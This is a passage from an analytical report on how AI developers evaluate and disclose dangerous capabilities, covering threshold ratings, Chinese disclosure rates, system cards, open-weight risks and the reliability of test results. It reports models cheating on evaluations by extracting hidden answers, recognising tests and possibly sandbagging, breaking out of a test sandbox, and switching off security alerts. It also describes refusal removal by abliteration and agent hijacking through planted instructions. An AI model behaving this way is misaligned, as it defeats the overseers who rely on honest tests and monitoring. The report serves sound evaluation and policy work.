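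Suppose two developers each have five models that are truly over a threshold. The first tests all five, detects 90% of the dangerous models it tests and publishes every result, so it would declare 4.5 crossings on average. The second tests 40% of its models, detects half of the dangerous ones it tests and publishes half of what it finds, so it would declare 0.5 on average. The first developer would look nine times as dangerous, though both have the same number of models over the threshold. Precautionary designations widen the gap, because a cautious developer also declares some models that don't have the capability.

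OpenAI's record is partly a result of its testing effort. It paid for long attacks on real software, obtained unpublished laboratory data and gave outside testers early access. Its models may also be more capable than most, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

Developers have reasons not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. A High or Critical rating commits OpenAI to expensive safeguards, and critics can then check that commitment. The Midas Project did this with GPT-5.3-Codex and complained. A company that had never rated the model would have avoided the complaint. But a Critical rating is also evidence of a powerful product, which may help sell GPT-6 Cyber to security firms.

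A model missing from the table could be safe, untested, tested in private, or unreleased. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, and the model appears to have no public rating. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach High for self-improvement, so an internal model could have reached that level earlier.

Even a published rating is easy to miss. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to Astra's card 19 days after publishing it, so anyone who read the card only at launch would have missed them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) also says that Google may update its cards with new evaluations.

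Readers also can't use the table to rank developers. GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, was rated below critical. Each company wrote its own scale, so the labels don't show which model was better at hacking.

### Whether any outside body has made its own determination

No outside body appears to have formally declared that a model crossed its developer's threshold. Outside testers usually report what they measured and let the company decide whether the model crossed it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning. But the institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about how well monitors work overall. The institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent.

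SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier ones. The report's summary contains no ruling on whether the model is High or Critical. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every one.

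On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker of chemical and biological risks. It pays for the public tests itself and publishes the underlying results. The tracker applies the same benchmarks to different companies' models, which could reduce the bias towards developers who disclose most. Someone still has to decide which score is too dangerous before the results can show that a model is over a threshold.

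The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have both reported models over thresholds that they set themselves. Those reports are the closest thing to independent determinations on the public record.

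## Which released models have no published evaluation?

Most models from China's leading AI developers have no published safety result of any kind. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%. The Indian Express published Reuters' account of the study as *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Western developers publish far more, but some of their models went on sale before they had a system card. In both China and the West, published evaluations seldom cover modified copies of open-weight models, or agents that one company builds on another's model.

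### The Chinese count

The nine companies are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Arab48, the researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. They recorded each model's release date, licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

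| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result tied to the model, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result tied to the model, but not available by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither of these | 13 | 1.5% |

Press accounts don't explain the remaining 13. SemiAnalysis probably found safety results that it couldn't match to a single release, such as a score for a whole family of models. Vague assurances are a less likely explanation, because SemiAnalysis didn't count general claims of evaluation as disclosures.

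An evaluation counted only if the developer published a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model. It could cover harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. A score for how often a chatbot insults people counted the same as a test of whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. The share of releases with a published dangerous-capability test is therefore at most 3.6%, and probably much lower.

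SemiAnalysis also did not count a flagship model's result toward its other sizes and versions, which makes the developers look worse. But even if each of the 31 results could fairly count for five releases, coverage would rise only to 155 of 857, or 18%, and most releases would still have no result.

The rule matters more when comparing the nine companies, because they name and number their versions differently. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank the companies on safety.

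The study also can't detect private tests. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but readers can't match that statement to results for any particular release. SemiAnalysis searched the developers' own documents, so a model tested only by outsiders would presumably be among the 813. Some of the DeepSeek and Alibaba models in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 study may be examples.

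SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards for major launches, but a fair comparison would have to include every small, old and experimental model that American companies have released since 2021. The American percentage would probably be higher than 3.6%, but lower than most people would guess from those system cards.

SemiAnalysis' narrower finding is more useful for tracking severe risks. It concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding doesn't depend on how small or old models are counted, but a developer that published only an excellent cyber test would still fall short.

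### Chinese releases since September

Chinese developers began to say more about dangerous capabilities just as SemiAnalysis' count ended. The table covers four of their leading models released from August to November 2026. "Nothing found" means public accounts of the release mention no result from the developer.

| Model | Cyberattack | Biology and chemistry | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
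| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, August) | Benchmark scores | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October) | A score on an internal benchmark | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Hy4 (Tencent, November) | A conclusion, without scores | A conclusion, without scores | Nothing found |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, November) | A general conclusion about "dangerous tasks" | The same general conclusion | Nothing found |

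Moonshot's result is the most informative because the company compared two versions of its model. It removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and the model then scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor, so Moonshot's models became better at hacking, but more slowly than they would have otherwise. Nobody had independently verified the scores when Moonshot announced them.

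Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) reports that Tencent's internal specialists found no sign of a higher risk that Hy4 would help people break into software. Tencent also said that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. In its launch announcement, Tencent (2026) promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". The cards could change SemiAnalysis' narrower finding only if they include a test for loss of control, which Tencent didn't mention at launch.

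*Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese news report from Kiến Thức, says Alibaba's internal evaluations found no evidence that Qwen4-Max could significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks, according to the company. Alibaba has withheld the full model's weights but plans to release smaller Qwen4 models for download. A separate statement from Alibaba is needed to establish whether its conclusion also covers those smaller models.

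The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 would count as disclosures under SemiAnalysis' definition, and the result for Qwen4-Max might. All three came out at launch. SemiAnalysis had found only nine such cases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, so two or three more in about two months is a real improvement. But no developer in the table has reported tests in all three risk areas, so the narrower finding seems to hold in early December.

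These companies also have a new reason to report that their models are bad at hacking. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) describes a draft government rule from October that would stop companies exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. A developer that wants to sell abroad might be content with a weak test and a low score. Moonshot's comparison is somewhat reassuring because the company published a high score for its own model, but Tencent and Alibaba gave no numbers.

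Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's cyber abilities. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes the plan. Customers of Z.AI's coding products got the model first. Selected security partners would then test it, and other developers could connect to it after that. Anyone would be able to download it, but only after further safety tests. Inferential Gap knew of no earlier Chinese release that a developer had staged for safety reasons, but criticised Z.AI for indicating in advance that the weights would follow in two weeks. The criticism is fair, because a developer can't know how long it will need to fix a problem it hasn't found yet.

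Outside organizations have run some of the missing tests. CAISI published an assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2, so the table of outside tests above is wrong where it lists "nothing found" for that model under CAISI. CAISI tested whether attackers could take over an agent running on the model, on which Z.AI had reported no results. It used 31 publicly known attacks, hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which broke out of the institute's test environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites, according to Ding and Anderson.

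Chinese companies are testing one another's models too. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found DeepSeek's version 4.1 much safer than earlier DeepSeek models. Fangcun also saw the model prioritize finishing a task over staying within its permitted limits. Global Times is a state newspaper and its article gives no scores, so anyone adding the result to a record should look for Fangcun's own assessment.

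### Comparing companies instead of releases

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares companies rather than individual models. Its summer 2025 index covered seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) did not.

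The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* added Alibaba to the companies it assessed. It found that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight, and that the rest of the industry remained "far behind on basic transparency". The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, before the releases of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, so four leading developers had replaced or updated their main models by the time the index was published. Another edition followed in summer 2026, and anyone using either edition should check which models each company was selling when evidence collection ended.

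Counting developers instead of releases can make testing coverage look much better. Z.AI, Moonshot and Tencent have each reported a cyber result for one recent model. A table of the nine Chinese developers could therefore show that a third of them have tested for cyber risk, even though each might have dozens of other models with no result. But counting by developer also shows whether a company has the staff and methods to run such tests at all, which is hard to see in a count of mostly small models.

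Tracking evaluations also shows whether companies keep their promises. Z.AI was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and it later told investors so in its prospectus. Inferential Gap cites an accountability tracker that found no evidence that, by the February 2025 deadline, Z.AI had acted on any of the five areas the commitments covered. The GLM-5.3 release, about a year and a half after that deadline, suggests that Z.AI has become more serious about testing.

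### Late and missing system cards

Western developers made it standard practice to publish a system card with each major model, but they have sometimes published one late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later.

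Google's explanation is the weaker of the two. Calling a model experimental warns customers that it may be unreliable, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

OpenAI had a better argument, since a comparison showing that a model is clearly weaker than one already tested can justify not testing it. But the comparison has to be published. If OpenAI had published even one page showing that GPT-4.1 scored below an evaluated model on biology and hacking tests, a record-keeper could have written "covered by comparison" instead of leaving the entry blank.

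California has since required transparency reports, which makes such omissions riskier for large developers, and calling a model experimental doesn't exempt it if the public can use it. But the requirement doesn't cover models below the law's compute threshold. OpenAI hasn't published the compute it used for GPT-4.1, so if a similar model came out today, outsiders couldn't tell whether the missing card broke the law.

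Disputes about American system cards have narrowed since 2025, when critics complained that cards didn't exist. In 2026 the Midas Project complained about what cards covered or left out. The suspected delay for Deep Think's card was seven days, compared with about three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

As in earlier launches, customers were using Tencent's Hy4 before its model card was ready. Delay does the most harm with open weights, because nobody can recall them after release, so the card needs to come out first. Tencent planned to publish the card and the weights at about the same time, which would leave outsiders no chance to object before people downloaded the model.

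### Modified copies

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can release altered versions, which they are rarely required or equipped to evaluate. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Alibaba's Qwen models are now among the most downloaded in the world, and other developers often build on them.

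People make some modified copies of models mainly to remove refusals. A technique called abliteration does this by finding and suppressing the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. It is fairly cheap and requires no retraining. Z.AI relies on trained-in refusals to protect downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. The newsletter Inferential Gap notes that the company did not say whether it would test the model after this kind of tampering, and calls such testing best practice for open-weight releases.

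Published cyberattack results for GLM-5.3 are a reasonable guide to what an abliterated copy (one with its refusals removed) can do, because removing the refusals would hardly make the model more compliant. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, found that the ordinary version refused none of its offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic also tested the model and got past its safeguards with fairly simple techniques. There is no similar guide for biology, where Z.AI appears to have published no result for the model with or without its refusals.

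Other copies gain abilities that the original lacked. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by leaving out training data, so a buyer with suitable data could try to restore the skill. The unfiltered version scored 90.5%, which suggests how much skill could be recovered. Before release, a developer could measure this risk by fine-tuning its own model on hacking material, then publish how much training it took to restore the score. Moonshot's announcement, as Reuters reported it, included no such test.

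Evaluating every modified copy would be impractical. The original developer is in the best position to test the worst likely modifications, and one good test could cover thousands of copies. Without such a test, the label "evaluated" applies only to the version the developer uploaded.

### Agents built on other companies' models

Companies that sell AI agents often build them on another company's model. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents, most of which run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

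A seller might point to the developer's own tests of the model, which cover part of the risk. If a model can't explain how to culture a virus, putting it in a web browser probably won't change much, although the browser may help it find the instructions. But the seller decides which tools the agent has, what it can do without asking, and how long it can run, and the developer's card can't cover combinations that didn't exist when it was written. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking, a danger that exists only when a model reads somebody's email or documents and can act on what it finds.

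Responsibility can also be hard to assign after something goes wrong. In October 2026 Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud service had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. Tencent replied that its Hunyuan models weren't responsible and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. If Hunyuan wasn't responsible, one company supplied the model and another supplied the tools and internet access. In a record that lists only models, the incident would appear under a company that didn't run the agent, or not appear at all.

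### Risks left out of the tests

A model can have many published results and still not have been tested for a particular danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) sorted about 195,000 questions from public benchmarks by the risks in the EU's code of practice. More than half of the questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without help.

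Developers and outside evaluators test for some of these abilities using tasks rather than lists of questions, so the study doesn't show that nobody tests for them. It does show that when a developer with a small safety team reports only standard public benchmarks, the model card may list many scores but include nothing about loss of control.

All four Chinese developers in the table above mentioned hacking or dangerous tasks in general, but none reported a loss-of-control test. Cyber tests are easier to run because a computer can check whether an attack worked, whereas a loss-of-control test has to detect behavior that a model may show only occasionally.

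Researchers outside the companies have some evidence on that last risk. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions, according to The Straits Times. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control by itself. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. An evaluator who recorded only the final score would have counted those answers as successes.

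### Whether the untested models are too weak to matter

The best defence of the current gaps in testing is that most untested models are far less capable than the leading ones. If GPT-6 Astra needs strong safeguards and a small Qwen model from 2023 obviously doesn't, evaluating the small model would waste time. This argument probably holds for the large majority of the 813 releases SemiAnalysis lists, since they go back to 2021 and many are old or small.

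It is a poor defence for the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by months rather than years.

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models with the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 with leading American systems | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese developers with American ones | 6 to 7 |

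The Mozilla and Epoch figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the NIST figure comes from The Straits Times. In the spring, CAISI estimated a longer gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American developers make their models harder to copy through distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American ones.

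Adding a lag of three to nine months to the dates when OpenAI first declared its models over a threshold gives a rough forecast of when the best open-weight models would reach a similar level.

| OpenAI's declaration | Date | Similar open-weight model expected |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry: High (ChatGPT agent, as a precaution) | July 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Cyberattack: High (GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution) | February 2026 | May to November 2026 |
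| Cyberattack: Critical (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | December 2026 to June 2027 |

By this forecast, the leading open-weight models have already reached the level at which OpenAI began applying its strongest biological safeguards, and have probably reached the equivalent level for hacking. The forecast is crude because the first two ratings were precautions and the estimates of the lag are based mostly on general skills. A company that filters its training data, as Moonshot did, may also fall further behind in hacking than in other areas.

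Direct tests of GLM-5.3 support the forecast for hacking to varying degrees. Anthropic found that the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos, which it had kept out of general release because of its hacking ability. On Z.AI's own benchmarks, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos at exploiting flaws. Irregular's tests showed a large gap between GLM-5.3 and the newest American model, GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. A downloadable model that approaches Mythos's hacking ability is worth testing before its release, even if Astra is much better.

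Attackers also don't need the best model. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. An open-weight model that crosses a threshold eight months after the leading model may even be more useful to attackers, since they can run it privately and nobody can cut off their access.

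Open-weight models have benefits that a testing rule should preserve. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, and small organisations can use such models to find flaws in software that nobody else will check. These benefits are good reasons to keep evaluations quick and to exempt weak models with a screening test that takes little work, like the one in METR's template, but they don't justify releasing the strongest models untested.

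The number of models that need a full evaluation is manageable. If each of the nine developers SemiAnalysis names released a new flagship every four months, they would release 27 a year. METR usually needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so one team could cover all 27 in six months to a year. Biology tests would add to the work, but a few teams could still test every Chinese flagship for the main dangers without examining the hundreds of smaller releases.

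## How far can a recorded result be relied on?

A published test result is good evidence about a model only if the model hasn't changed much since the test, the testers drew out most of what it could do, and outsiders can check the claim. Even the best evaluators of 2026 had trouble meeting these conditions.

### One name, several versions

Developers often keep a model's name when they change the model, its tools or its safeguards. For example, the UK's AISI published results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within about a month.

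The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving the computers that control industrial equipment.

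AISI then got access to a newer version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported much better results.

| Version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| First version, April | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |
| Newer version, May | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

Any record that still listed "cannot finish Cooling Tower" in late May was out of date. It was wrong about the newer version, which had finished the test at least once, and a single success is enough to show that a model can do something.

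It is harder to tell whether the newer version was really better at The Last Ones. Suppose the two versions were equally good. Together they finished nine of 20 attempts, and Fisher's exact test gives the chance that exactly k of those nine successes would go to the first version:

chance = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) ÷ C(20, 9)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The chances for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 add up to 31,060 ÷ 167,960, or about 18%. A gap at least this large in the other direction is equally likely, so the total is about 37% (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they accept a difference as real.

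Ten attempts with each version are therefore too few to show either that the newer one was better or that the two were equal. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each version to have a good chance of proving the difference. A model recorded as "never finished" may also still be able to finish, since a model with a 10% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

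The shared name has also confused comparisons with other models. Epoch AI combined results from several hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had nonetheless seen little difference between the two models. One likely reason is that the name Mythos Preview also covers an "early" version, which was much weaker than the one that went to selected customers in April. METR tested an early version, so its result and AISI's May result are for different models.

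The table of outside tests above is wrong where it lists "nothing found" under AISI for several models. In its two posts, AISI published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex in its comparisons.

A result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra writes exploits far more often for vetted users than for users under its default limits, so changing which limits apply to which users matters as much as releasing a new version. Whether the law requires a retest depends largely on whether the developer considers a change material, so the lack of a new report is poor evidence that nothing important has changed.

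Developers also withdraw old versions, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators keep access to a model after it is replaced.

### Why open-weight models need different tests

People can keep making an open-weight model more capable after they download it, by connecting it to better tools or training it with a method that nobody knew about when the developer tested it. The result for the original version is therefore a lower limit on what a copy may be able to do.

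The developer has to switch off the model's filters and also allow for trained-in refusals, which can hide what the model knows. Suppose a model answers 35 of 100 virology questions correctly and refuses another 40, of which it could have answered 25 correctly. Its score would be 60 without the refusals, but the recorded score is 35. A developer that rules out the danger when a model scores below 50 would wrongly do so here.

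The developer should also repeat the test on a copy of the model fine-tuned on material related to the danger. Researchers commonly use this kind of fine-tuning to find out the most a model can do.

Developers can't test a model against methods that don't exist yet or add filters to copies people have already downloaded, so open weights call for a wide safety margin. The same tests are useful for closed models, because someone who stole the weights would be in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model.

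### How a scoring rule can decide a threshold

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In its interim submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

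METR calculated the result in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change the result. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts. The task could therefore be beyond the model's horizon, within it, or exactly at it.

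If a developer had set a threshold at 60 hours, the whole interval under METR's usual rule would be below it, and the developer could report that it had ruled the capability out. If METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the interval would be too wide to settle the question. If METR counted cheating as success, the model would be far above the threshold.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the test again, but an evaluator may not have time to do that before a release. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often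 a model cheats, so two careful evaluators could get different rates.

The rule also changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate, nearly seven working weeks, would put it far ahead of both. The cheating might itself be evidence that a model has reached a hacking threshold, since finding hidden answers takes some of the skills an attacker needs.

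METR still assessed the danger, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol is below the lower High threshold. METR's published conclusion is compatible with that claim but doesn't confirm it, so it would be a mistake to record the rating as "confirmed by METR".

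### Effort and realism

How much computation evaluators allow can matter as much as the scoring. In its suite of shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

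AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens in the network simulations, and reported in its April post that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A well-funded attacker could let it run for longer, so "did not finish" means only that the model didn't finish within the token limit.

The simulations were also easier than real attacks because they had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A reader needs to know about both the budget, which may make a model look weaker than it is, and the lack of defenders, which may make it look stronger.

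### Models that recognise tests

On 3 December, OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* (2026), which explains how it checks whether models behave as it intends. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says this ability grows with each generation, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. As a result, OpenAI may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

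Some models from developers other than OpenAI can also detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

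The main worry with dangerous-capability tests is that a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic says a model could do this because a person instructed it to or because it chose to. A sandbagging model would look safer than it is, and developers rely most on low scores when they rule out a danger.

Tests of how a model behaves can make it look safer or less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although models might be expected to behave better when they know someone is watching.

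The difference seems to depend on what the model takes the test to be for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was checking whether it respected warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was checking whether it could resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook genuine warnings for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

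This is good evidence that recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. But the test situations only roughly matched the real ones, and the study measured how agents respond to warnings, so readers can't use it to work out how to adjust a score for biology or hacking.

METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI and METR could catch that, they would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't settle whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

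Developers can also monitor what models do in training and in use, as OpenAI already does. But monitoring can fail. Infobae describes a case in which an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), relying on a report in The Decoder, says AISI has warned British policymakers that monitoring is advancing too slowly compared with the models. If that is right, monitoring can't yet make up for unreliable tests.

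### What a good report contains

STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is a good way to check whether a developer has published enough for readers to judge its claim. McCaslin and colleagues divide the standard's 28 criteria into six groups.

| Group | What the report should include | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer | Whether the test has much to do with the danger |
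| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions, how the developer wrote the marking rules, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Whether lenient or inconsistent marking affected the score |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, and techniques for drawing out ability | Whether a low score reflects a weak attempt |
| Performance | Average or best scores, number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Whether chance could explain the result |
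| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they performed, or why there were none and what the developer used instead | Whether "better than experts" means anything |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, a forecast, time allowed before release, and any notable disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a test with one kind of grading and a human baseline has to meet 23 of them.

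The marking details matter because developers sometimes change a public test. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into one with open-ended questions. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a score on the new version can't be compared with one on the original, even though both versions have the same name.

Developers will probably find the last group the hardest to accept. A company that got its results two days before launch had little time to act on them, and few companies will want to admit that. Staff disagreement about whether a model crossed a threshold would also be embarrassing to publish, but it would be one of the most useful things a reader could learn.

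McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemistry and biology, but think it would be fairly easy to extend. By its criteria, AISI's posts on Mythos Preview report the number of attempts and the token budget well, but they identify the version tested only as a "newer checkpoint". METR's report on Sol is a good example of how to show results under different conditions.

### Tracing a score to its source

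Evaluation Cards, the reporting tool by Reuel and colleagues, gathers results that other people have already published. A developer doesn't have to fill in another form, which is why it may spread faster than a checklist. The tool traces each score through up to five levels:

- the family of related benchmarks
- the collection that includes the benchmark, if there is one
- the benchmark itself
- the part of the benchmark that the score covers
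- the measure, such as accuracy.

For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on only the advanced section of MATH-500, one version of the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, published the score.

The tool also flags whether the settings needed to repeat a test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other results. The median benchmark's documentation had only 10.7% of the information the tool checks for. Where a developer and an outsider both reported results, developers supplied 0.0% of the settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders supplied 16.6%.

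Evaluation Cards can show that information is missing, but not that a score is right. The tool also has to match different names for the same model, which creates a risk in cases like Mythos Preview, where two versions shared a name. If the tool treated them as one model, it would hide the most important difference between them.

### How much access outsiders get

Outsiders who want to check a developer's claim by testing the model themselves need suitable access. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it exactly. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they think match the three standards the code mentions.

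| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching standard in the code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send questions and read the outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
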